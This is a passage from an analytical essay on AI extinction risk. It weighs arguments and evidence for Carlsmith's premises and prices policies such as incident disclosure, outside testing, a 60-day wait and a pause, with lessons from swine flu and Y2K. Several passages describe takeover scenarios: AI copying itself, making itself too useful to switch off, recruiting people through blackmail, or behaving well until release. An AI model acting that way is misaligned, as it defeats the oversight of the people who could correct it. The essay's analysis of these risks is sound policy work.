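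Thorstad is less convincing about the informal evidence. He accepts that training sometimes goes wrong in small ways, as when an agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. But he thinks language models understand people too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify what people would object to, but it is weaker evidence of what a model will do when its training has rewarded something else.

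Thorstad also asks for proof that a wide range of agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the agents in use cause great damage by seeking it. If companies ran 1,000 independent agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. But the well-behaved agents might then help to stop any that did, which is a reason to doubt Carlsmith's fifth premise.

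### Could they take it?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concentrate on the physical obstacles in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. AI systems need people to generate their electricity, make their chips and repair their data centres. A superintelligence would presumably know this and protect us, much as we have reason to protect the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran the whole economy, from the mines to the chip factories. Automating all of that would take many steps, and people could stop at any of them.

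This is a good argument against sudden extinction but a weaker one against loss of control, since a ruler who depends on farmers can control them without killing them. Carlsmith lists ways an AI system might get people to work for it, including wages, persuasion and blackmail. But he also stresses that factories and experiments take time and money and are hard to hide.

Much of the dispute is about how much an AI could do through intelligence alone. Soares thinks an AI would mainly need superior thinking to gain a decisive advantage. In his view, it could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed through every human body, and hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work.

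Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish what an AI system can do from its power to change its surroundings. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They argue that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would cause problems on small tasks, and its developers would fix or withdraw it long before anyone let it run a factory. They also doubt that any system could forecast political events much better than trained people, because so much depends on chance.

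Their account works well for faults that show early, but less well for a system that behaves properly on small tasks because it is waiting for a bigger opportunity to misbehave. Carlsmith and Soares worry most about this case.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess three arguments in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that people could intervene at a series of checkpoints. The second is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and like Hoes and Gilardi, they find little evidence for it. The third is that AI endangers humanity only through human carelessness or malice, so we should work on those instead of takeover scenarios. They reply that this advice is empty if every failure to control a machine counts as carelessness, and that finding out which kinds of carelessness matter may require studying takeover scenarios.

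On checkpoints, Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to intervene once superintelligence exists, because it could copy itself to many places or make itself too useful to switch off. Their argument relies heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than people in nearly every field, from which they infer that it could hack and persuade its way past any barrier. But being much better than people at hacking doesn't guarantee a way into every computer, just as being much better at chess doesn't guarantee a win from a hopeless position.

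There is better evidence about the earlier checkpoints, where people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute (where Uuk works) proposed in 2023. But one failed voluntary pause doesn't show what governments would do after a serious accident.

Carlsmith expects a frightening AI failure to provoke new laws and perhaps international bans, citing countries' strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares answers that Covid-19 cost around 10 trillion dollars and still didn't lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thinks few AI failures would do a trillion dollars of damage without killing everyone, so there may be no failure that serves as a warning.

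### Which premises have evidence behind them?

Disputes of this kind are mostly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about present facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the root of each disagreement. On average, 40 percent of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26 percent were forecasts, 19 percent concerned present facts and 11 percent concerned values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could make the failures of bad ones recoverable.

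Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, though the result matches what worried and sceptical forecasters found when they worked together. It also helps explain why news about the latest models changes so few minds, since that news bears mostly on Carlsmith's early premises and people disagree more about the later ones.

The evidence for premise 1 has become very strong. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis from early 2026, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, though it forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February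 2026 progress report*, and METR has since added longer ones.

These measurements cover only part of what premise 1 requires. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to check for correctness. Skill in persuasion and military strategy may not improve at the same rate as skill in software engineering. By definition, a model also fails at half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share METR's results as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work.

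Premise 2 is also hard to doubt now. Carlsmith's main reservation was that collections of specialised programs might do the work without any of them planning ahead, but companies are competing to build the agents whose time horizons METR measures.

If we set the first two premises to 100 percent and keep Carlsmith's other figures from 2021, the total rises from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. Proving that capable agents are possible and that people want them therefore can't alone raise his estimate above 10 percent. Anyone with a much higher estimate must either think the later premises are more likely than he did in 2021 or expect AI to take over in a way that his premises leave out. Rapid progress might be a reason to assign the later premises higher probabilities, since Carlsmith thought it would leave less time to learn from failures.

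Premise 3 also has some evidence, though it is less direct. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It chopped as fast as it could, which led to deforestation in new surroundings.

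Thorstad answers that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he expects unwanted goals to become rarer as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. Wanting keys is also very different from wanting power over humanity. The experiments make it more plausible that developers will get goals they didn't intend, but they don't show that those goals would be dangerous or that developers would miss them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists another relevant condition, whether AI systems can tell that they are in training. A system that can tell might behave well only until its release.

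Premise 4 has small precedents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, but none caused damage near a trillion dollars. Nobody has observed anything like premise 5. Past accidents with other technologies show that people often contain a failure and learn from it, but those technologies did not act to avoid containment. Premise 6 is mostly a judgement about value, and no measurement of AI systems could settle it. Some people think a future run by machines could be good, and Carlsmith allows for this by leaving a 5 percent chance that premise 6 is false.

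## How large a response an uncertain risk warrants

Two voters could work through Carlsmith's premises and both settle on a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, yet one might want to halt development while the other thinks even a disclosure law would go too far. They may disagree about how much each measure would reduce the risk, what society would give up by adopting it, or whether people not yet born should count.

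In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk from AI depends on the choices of developers and governments, and he objects to treating it as a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, we can't decide how much to do from the probability of disaster alone, because the value of a precaution depends on how much it changes that probability.

### What a smaller risk is worth

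Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. American agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million, which is not the price of any particular person. Suppose a crash barrier lowers the chance of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 drivers, so that on average it saves one life. If each driver would pay $1,000 for the barrier, together they would pay $10 million to save that life.

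At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a person. Few measures would remove the whole risk. A measure that lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, is worth $10,000 a person, and one that lowers it by 0.01 points is worth $1,000. If a measure costs $3,000 a person, a voter should support it if they expect the larger reduction and oppose it if they expect the smaller one.

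In general, a measure is worth its cost if

*p* × *f* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *f* is the fraction of the risk that the measure removes, *V* is the value of what people would lose and *C* is the cost. A tenfold error about *f* matters exactly as much as a tenfold error about *p*.

The $10 million figure comes from people's choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. It may not hold for large risks, because nobody can pay more than they have. It also leaves out anything that makes extinction worse than eight billion separate deaths.

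### Jones on spending against AI risk

The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

In Jones's model, people spend part of their income on reducing the risk for ten years, after which humanity either dies out or survives. Without any spending, the risk of extinction is 1 percent. At most half of that risk can be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. On these baseline assumptions, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

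| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

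Making the spending more effective can lower the best amount to spend, because less money is then needed to reduce the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly when the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

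These percentages seem much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, or about $85,000 a person, reduces risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth only $25,000 a person. Even the first dollars, which reduce risk the most, buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety each, so the best amount to spend should be zero. Jones seems to have mismatched his units. In the March 2025 draft, he counts ten years of spending when he calculates the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates the cost.

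The case for more modest spending is still good. One percent of a single year's GDP is $850 a person, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by 0.0085 percentage points, less than a hundredth of a 1 percent risk. Nobody has shown that money would achieve this, but assuming it would is much less demanding than assuming that nothing would help. Someone who believes that nothing would help should spend nothing, however frightened they are.

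Economists have also asked whether anyone should build the technology at all. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, and still find it worth developing only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. Extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer, so it can't compensate them for much risk of death. But Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also made them live longer, because they would be risking years of life to gain more years of life.

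### Fear that ignores the odds

People often respond to frightening risks without doing these kinds of calculations. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. In one experiment he describes, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. They would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance.

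Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks this helps explain some of the public reaction to abandoned waste dumps, anthrax and Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. He wants institutions that can restrain policies based on ungrounded fears.

His account suggests a way to look for disproportion without knowing the true risk. We can ask people who support a pause in AI development whether they would still support it if the risk were a hundredth of what they think. If they would, the probability has little effect on their judgment. We should ask opponents the reverse question, since someone who would reject a disclosure law even at a 30 percent risk of extinction is also ignoring the odds.

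People can neglect a danger as well as panic about it. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an essay for *The New Republic*, Sunstein observes that people are far more likely to protect themselves when someone reminds them of cases that went wrong. Nobody can remember a case of human extinction, so people are likely to be complacent about it, but films have also given them vivid pictures of killer robots. The psychology alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

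### Precaution without a probability

Some people would rather not assign probabilities to a danger this uncertain, and appeal instead to the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires action against any activity that might cause serious harm, even without proof that it would.

Sunstein objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle mainly because it forbids everything, including the precautions. A regulator who blocks a new drug because it might kill people also leaves patients untreated, which might kill them. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. It favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but still requires regulators to consider what they would give up by choosing it. Wearing a helmet in case of falling rocks is a sensible use of this principle, while never leaving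 the house gives up too much.

The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks the precautionary principle can survive Sunstein's objection if it requires precautions to be proportionate. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the standard used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer those with lower costs and fewer harmful side effects.

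Suppose someone argues that a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify a worldwide halt to AI, which governments would enforce with military strikes if necessary. Such strikes could also plausibly lead to nuclear war, so the same standard would rule out the halt. To defend the halt, that person needs a stricter standard of evidence that the AI danger meets and the war danger doesn't. Neither standard would rule out requiring companies to report serious incidents, because nobody has described a plausible way for an incident report to cause a catastrophe.

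This test is useful for a danger with no agreed probability, and it accounts for the possibility that a precaution may itself be catastrophic, which calculations like Jones's can miss. But the result depends on how much evidence counts as "plausible", and people will argue about that much as they argue about probabilities. Steel's efficiency condition also requires some judgment of how well each precaution works, since otherwise the least burdensome one would always be chosen.

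### Pascal's mugging

Another worry is that multiplying probability by harm could justify almost anything. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic to kill a trillion trillion people. You think there is one chance in a trillion that this is true. The expected number of deaths is a trillion, so the calculation favors handing over your wallet. If you lower your estimate, the stranger can name a bigger number. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Pascal's argument for betting on God, and Nick Bostrom published a well-known version in 2009.

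Philosophers disagree about why you should keep the wallet. Some would ignore probabilities below a certain level, some would limit how much any outcome can matter, and others think a claim becomes less believable as the number of victims grows. Each proposal has awkward consequences. If everyone ignored one-in-a-billion risks, for example, they might together ignore a billion of them.

Some arguments about extinction are open to the objection that they support disproportionate responses. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that, if the future could contain enough people, cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion lives. Anyone who accepts that calculation could justify enormous sacrifices for a negligible chance of preventing extinction.

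The objection does not apply to an argument that uses ordinary probabilities and ordinary numbers of people. About one American home in 400 has a fire in a given year, and people don't raise this objection to fire insurance. The earlier valuation of $10,000 a person assumed a 1 percent risk and a measure that would cut that risk by a tenth, and it counted no future generations. It could still be wrong, because the risk may be smaller or the measure useless, but it doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number.

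A high probability of disaster doesn't always answer the objection, though. If the risk is 10 percent but a project would lower it by only one part in a trillion, spending much on the project is justified only if the future population would be vast. We therefore have to consider how much a measure would change the probability of disaster, as well as the danger itself.

### Four measures and their costs

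On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed an outline for legislation, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed outside testers could block a model's training or release. Other outsiders would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do. Companies would also have to hold back models that became more capable without matching gains in safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Amodei and his competitors Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had all backed outside testing in July, though they disagreed about the US government's role.

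The newest proposal was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). It is meant to slow a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

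If AI would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million a year. Each year of delay would then mean 6 million more deaths. Since there are about eight billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average.

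In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate the delay to superintelligence. If AI's medical benefits also came 126 days later, about 2.1 million more people would die, or 0.026 percent of humanity. If the wait removed a twentieth of the extinction risk, it would be worthwhile only if that risk were at least about 0.5 percent (20 times 0.026 percent).

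The table applies the same calculation to four measures. The delays and benefits are invented, except for the 126 days. For disclosure, the table uses an assumed cost of $1 billion and no delay, and converts the money into lives at $10 million each.

| Measure | Delay | Cost in lives | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if extinction risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None | 100 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
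| Outside testing | 14 days | 230,000 | 5% | 0.06% |
| A 60-day wait | 126 days | 2.1 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| A general pause | 5 years | 30 million | 20% | 1.9% |

On these assumptions, for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, the wait is proportionate and the pause is excessive. At 5 percent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, all four measures are worthwhile. At 0.1 percent, only disclosure and testing are.

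We can also use the table without choosing a single probability. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any risk from 0.1 to 10 percent. Disclosure and testing are worthwhile across the whole range, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on them. The wait is worthwhile across most of the range, and the pause only towards the top.

When a range includes some probabilities high enough to justify a measure and others that are too low, people can read the evidence correctly and still disagree about the measure, because they need a further principle to decide. A cautious person may act on the highest figure, while someone who thinks restrictions on freedom always need strong justification may act on the lowest. Others will take some sort of average.

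The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If AI would prevent half of all deaths instead of a tenth, the threshold rises to 2.6 percent for the wait and 9.4 percent for the pause. This helps explain how Amodei can be so worried and still oppose a pause. In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But if future generations matter as much as one more population of today's size, every threshold in the table falls by half.

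The measures also overlap. If testing and a wait have already removed part of the risk, a pause has less left to remove, so the threshold for a pause should be higher than the table shows.

### When a choice can't be undone

Extinction is permanent, while a government can lift a pause on AI development. This is a reason to wait, but only if people can learn something in the meantime.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the next generation of AI is uncontrollable. Building it gains 100 points if it's safe and loses 1,000 if it isn't. The expected value of building now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 points, which is better than never building. But suppose also that a year of testing would reveal whether the system is safe, and that the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 points to 90. Developers could then build the system only if it's safe, for an expected value of 0.95 × 90,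 or 85.5 points, nearly twice the value of building now.

If developers learn nothing from the year of testing, they face the same risk for a smaller benefit, and waiting is a mistake because the expected value falls to 35.5 points. A wait of 60 to 90 days is therefore worth much more if evaluators have access to the new model and tests that could find a serious problem. Under Anthropic's 14-day version, staff can make some use of the wait because they can use the new model for safety and security work from the start.

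Delay also has irreversible effects, such as the deaths of people waiting for a cure. A pause could have political effects that outlast it, such as giving a rival state a lead that other countries never close.

### Too little, too much, or in the wrong place

Some critics think the waiting period is disproportionately short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing to 85. In the model Gould and Bostock used, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is nearly as good. Even a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could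 greatly reduce the risk.

A measure can be worth adopting even if it leaves most of the danger in place. Someone who accepts Häggström's view of the fog should want a stronger law than the wait, but that is no reason to vote against the wait unless passing it would make the stronger law less likely.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it. If a pause stopped careful developers and let reckless rivals take the lead, it would increase the risk, so a higher estimate of the danger would strengthen the case against it. But the same reasoning favours a pause that binds everyone, provided governments can check whether others are complying.

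David Sacks said of AI fears in September, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He objects to Amodei's plan for a different reason. He calls it "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms shape regulation for their own benefit. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many businesses making small custom models can't. If testing costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of it on testing, while a company with $20 million in revenue spends all of it.

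This is a serious objection to a rule that covers every developer. Amodei's plan avoids much of it by covering only companies near the frontier, although a new competitor would still face the costs of compliance as it caught up. Weaker competition, higher prices and slower progress in medicine are harms to weigh against the rule's benefits, but weaker competition doesn't make catastrophe less likely. Exempting small developers also carries a risk, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. A testing rule could therefore be proportionate for a company training the world's most capable model and excessive for a ten-person firm adapting an old one to read invoices.

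## What later outcomes can and cannot show

Later outcomes will provide very little evidence about whether moderate estimates of extinction risk were right, so waiting for them would be of little help to someone who can't decide between a waiting period and a pause.

Suppose a worried person puts the risk over the next decade at 10 percent and a sceptic puts it at 1 percent. Both expect humanity to survive, the worried person with 90 percent confidence and the sceptic with 99 percent. If humanity does survive, Bayes' rule has us multiply the odds between their views by the ratio of those two figures:

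0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

A safe decade therefore favours the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who began with even odds between the two views would end at about 52 to 48, and their estimate of the next decade's risk would fall from 5.5 to 5.3 percent. If every decade carried the same risk, the odds would reach 20 to 1 only after more than three safe centuries.

Survival is much stronger evidence against a near-certain prediction of catastrophe. The engineer who is sure that AI will kill everyone by 2030 gives survival almost no chance, so reaching 2031 would all but refute the prediction. Someone who had put the risk at 90 percent would also look badly wrong, because the sceptic would have given survival nearly ten times the probability they did.

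Many forecasts together can show whose probabilities are more accurate, though a single outcome can't. Suppose a worried person gives each of 100 unrelated events a 10 percent chance, and a sceptic gives each 1 percent. If only one happens, the results favour the sceptic by about 1,250 to 1. If ten happen, they favour the worried person by nearly two million to 1. Each event shifts the odds a little, and the shifts multiply. Forecasting tournaments work this way, although people's accuracy in them has had almost no connection with their views on extinction. A hundred forecasts about AI would be less informative, because many would depend on the same thing, how fast models improve.

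### Averted or never likely

A quiet outcome is even harder to interpret if people acted on the warning. In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist Brian Arthur (2000) tells a fable about a town that hires rat preventers at great expense before the year 1000. When the year arrives, no rats appear, and the town's leaders complain about the bill.

When people take precautions against a threat, the absence of harm is weaker evidence that the threat was unreal. Suppose a real threat has an 80 percent chance of causing harm if nobody acts, and precautions remove nine-tenths of that chance. With precautions, people escape harm 92 percent of the time if the threat is real and 100 percent of the time if it isn't, so the absence of harm favours "unreal" by only 1.09 to 1. Without precautions, people would escape a real threat only 20 percent of the time, and the absence of harm would favour "unreal"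 by 5 to 1. The best evidence on whether precautions averted a disaster therefore comes from places that took few of them.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's examples of overblown fears include two such cases, the American swine flu programme of 1976 and the millennium computer bug. They don't call either a moral panic.

### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 a flu virus normally found in pigs infected more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it. But most cases were mild, and investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns. Walter Dowdle (2006) recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that nobody had encountered such a situation before.

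The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March and agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most of them privately put the chance between 2 and 20 percent but didn't discuss these figures at the meeting. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report in *Reflections* that senior health officials were proud of having refused to give President Gerald Ford a number. The officials proposed vaccinating the whole country because, in the words of the memo that recommended it, the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness" (quoted by two of the programme's leaders, Sencer and Millar, 2006, in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*).

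In September, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published an economic analysis that drew on expert estimates and assumed a 10 percent chance of an epidemic. An epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody took precautions, so the expected loss was about $600 million. By this rough calculation, a programme with a federal budget of $137 million needed to prevent just under a quarter of that loss to be worth the money. The full analysis was less favourable to vaccinating everyone. Schoenbaum and colleagues found that a programme limited to adults aged 25 and over would be justified if more than 59 percent of them accepted the vaccine.

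Vaccination began in October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, about a fifth of the population. That was slightly less than the quarter Goode and Ben-Yehuda give, and well short of 59 percent of adults. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* cites a review that found about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in total.

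The pandemic never came, and the vaccine can't have been the reason, because the virus didn't spread beyond Fort Dix in the roughly eight months between the outbreak and the first injections. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* suggests why. It estimates that each infected recruit at the camp passed the virus to 1.2 others on average. An outbreak dies out when that number stays below 1. Recruits in barracks mix much more closely than most people do, so the virus probably couldn't have sustained itself outside the camp. However, researchers calculated the figure only decades later.

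The officials may still have judged the odds correctly. If the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent, there would be none nine times out of ten. Neustadt and Fineberg make the better criticism that the officials treated two decisions with different deadlines as one. Manufacturers had to start quickly, partly because farmers were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs in which the vaccine grew. The injections could have waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

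Sencer and Millar reply that officials feared the virus would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. They think it's better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake, though they concede that the decision to begin injections based on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate. Edwin Kilbourne, who had pressed for immediate vaccination, still defends it in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006). But sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak.

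Making the vaccine looks proportionate to a 10 percent risk. Injecting tens of millions of healthy people after eight months without a second outbreak is much harder to defend, even based only on what people knew in October 1976.

### The millennium bug

Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, which meant that many computers would mistake 2000 for 1900. Organisations around the world spent as much as $500 billion on the problem, according to Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005). When 2000 arrived, very little happened. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) mentions hundreds of reported faults, none of which caused serious disruption.

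The Y2K bug could do harm. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the problem, describes in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) a Swedish nuclear plant that set its clocks forward as a test in 1998. The computers didn't recognise the date, so they shut down the reactor. When Chrysler ran a similar test at a car factory, the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out. One fault that nobody caught in time miscalculated the ages of pregnant women at nine British hospitals, and more than 150 women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

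Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted, largely by comparing countries that prepared differently. Australia, Britain and the United States ran huge programmes to check and replace equipment. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe mostly ignored it, as did many small businesses everywhere. If exhaustive checking had prevented a disaster, the places that skipped it should have suffered one, but they too had only minor trouble. Quiggin thinks that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems beforehand and fixed the rest only if they failed.

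One reply is that the unprepared countries had less to lose. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the research firm IDC blamed hype for $70 billion of the world's Y2K spending. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, objected that IDC drew on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers. His objection is reasonable for Vietnam but not for Italy. IDC estimated total spending at $320 billion, so even IDC attributed only about a fifth of it to hype.

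Thomas has a better answer for Italy, which was less neglectful than it seemed. He cites figures showing it spent about $97 per telephone line on the Y2K problem in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. Latecomers also benefited because suppliers had already corrected many products and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait and copy as well. That is a fair question about Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools first.

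The comparison therefore can't show what would have happened if nobody had done anything. It does count against the claim that each country needed an exhaustive programme of its own, especially since supporters of such programmes had made a prediction that failed. In September 1999, the Senate committee was particularly concerned about possible breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. When those countries had little trouble, the committee called the result "somewhat surprising" and suggested that it had underestimated last-minute repairs and backup plans. The committee may have been right, but an explanation found afterwards deserves less weight than a successful prediction.

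Much of the relevant evidence was available before midnight on 31 December 1999. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 without serious failures. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 percent of failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed so far, Quiggin applied that ratio and predicted that none would fail in 2000. This inference was too quick, because Gartner also expected chips inside machinery to fail together when the date changed. But in the last quarter of 1999, tests lowered the predicted failure rate for those chips from 2 or 3 percent to 0.001 percent. The Senate committee still considers the $100 billion of American spending justified by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. That argument supports the early repairs better than it supports the alarm that continued into December.

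Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, became less worried about the millennium bug before 2000 arrived (*The Millennium Bug*, 1999). In July 1998, he gave serious national disruption in Britain a 5 percent chance and no measurable economic damage a 20 percent chance. The possibility of unrest had already influenced his decision to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well. The university then checked its systems, from payrolls to particle accelerators, and found no bug that would have seriously affected its work if everyone had ignored it. Anderson published his reasons not to panic on 11 December 1999.

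Few managers had an incentive to follow him. Quiggin points out that a manager who skipped the checks risked blame and lawsuits for any failure, while one who paid for them could credit the checks if nothing went wrong. Quiggin and Thomas disagree about how much of the work was necessary, but neither thinks the episode discredits expert warnings in general. Quiggin, writing as John Q (2009), says in *An echo of Y2K* that nobody had studied the bug with proper scientific care, and he contrasts it with the "all too real problem of climate change".

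### AI warnings that have met evidence

Some warnings about AI are now old enough to check. Each combines a claim about what a system can do with a claim about the harm that will follow.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs. The company withheld the full model, explaining in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages, then published the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

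The delay probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse. Two recent graduates had built and released a copy in August, and no wave of abuse followed their release or OpenAI's. But OpenAI could only report misuse that someone noticed. The claim about capability was correct, and some of the harm came later with better models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 sites written mostly by AI in spring 2023 and more than 1,000 two years later, though the count doesn't show how many readers those sites misled. OpenAI's warning seems to have been several years early and wrong about which model would lead to harm.

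Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings made with AI, would deceive voters. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, above extreme weather and war. People could already make such fakes. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

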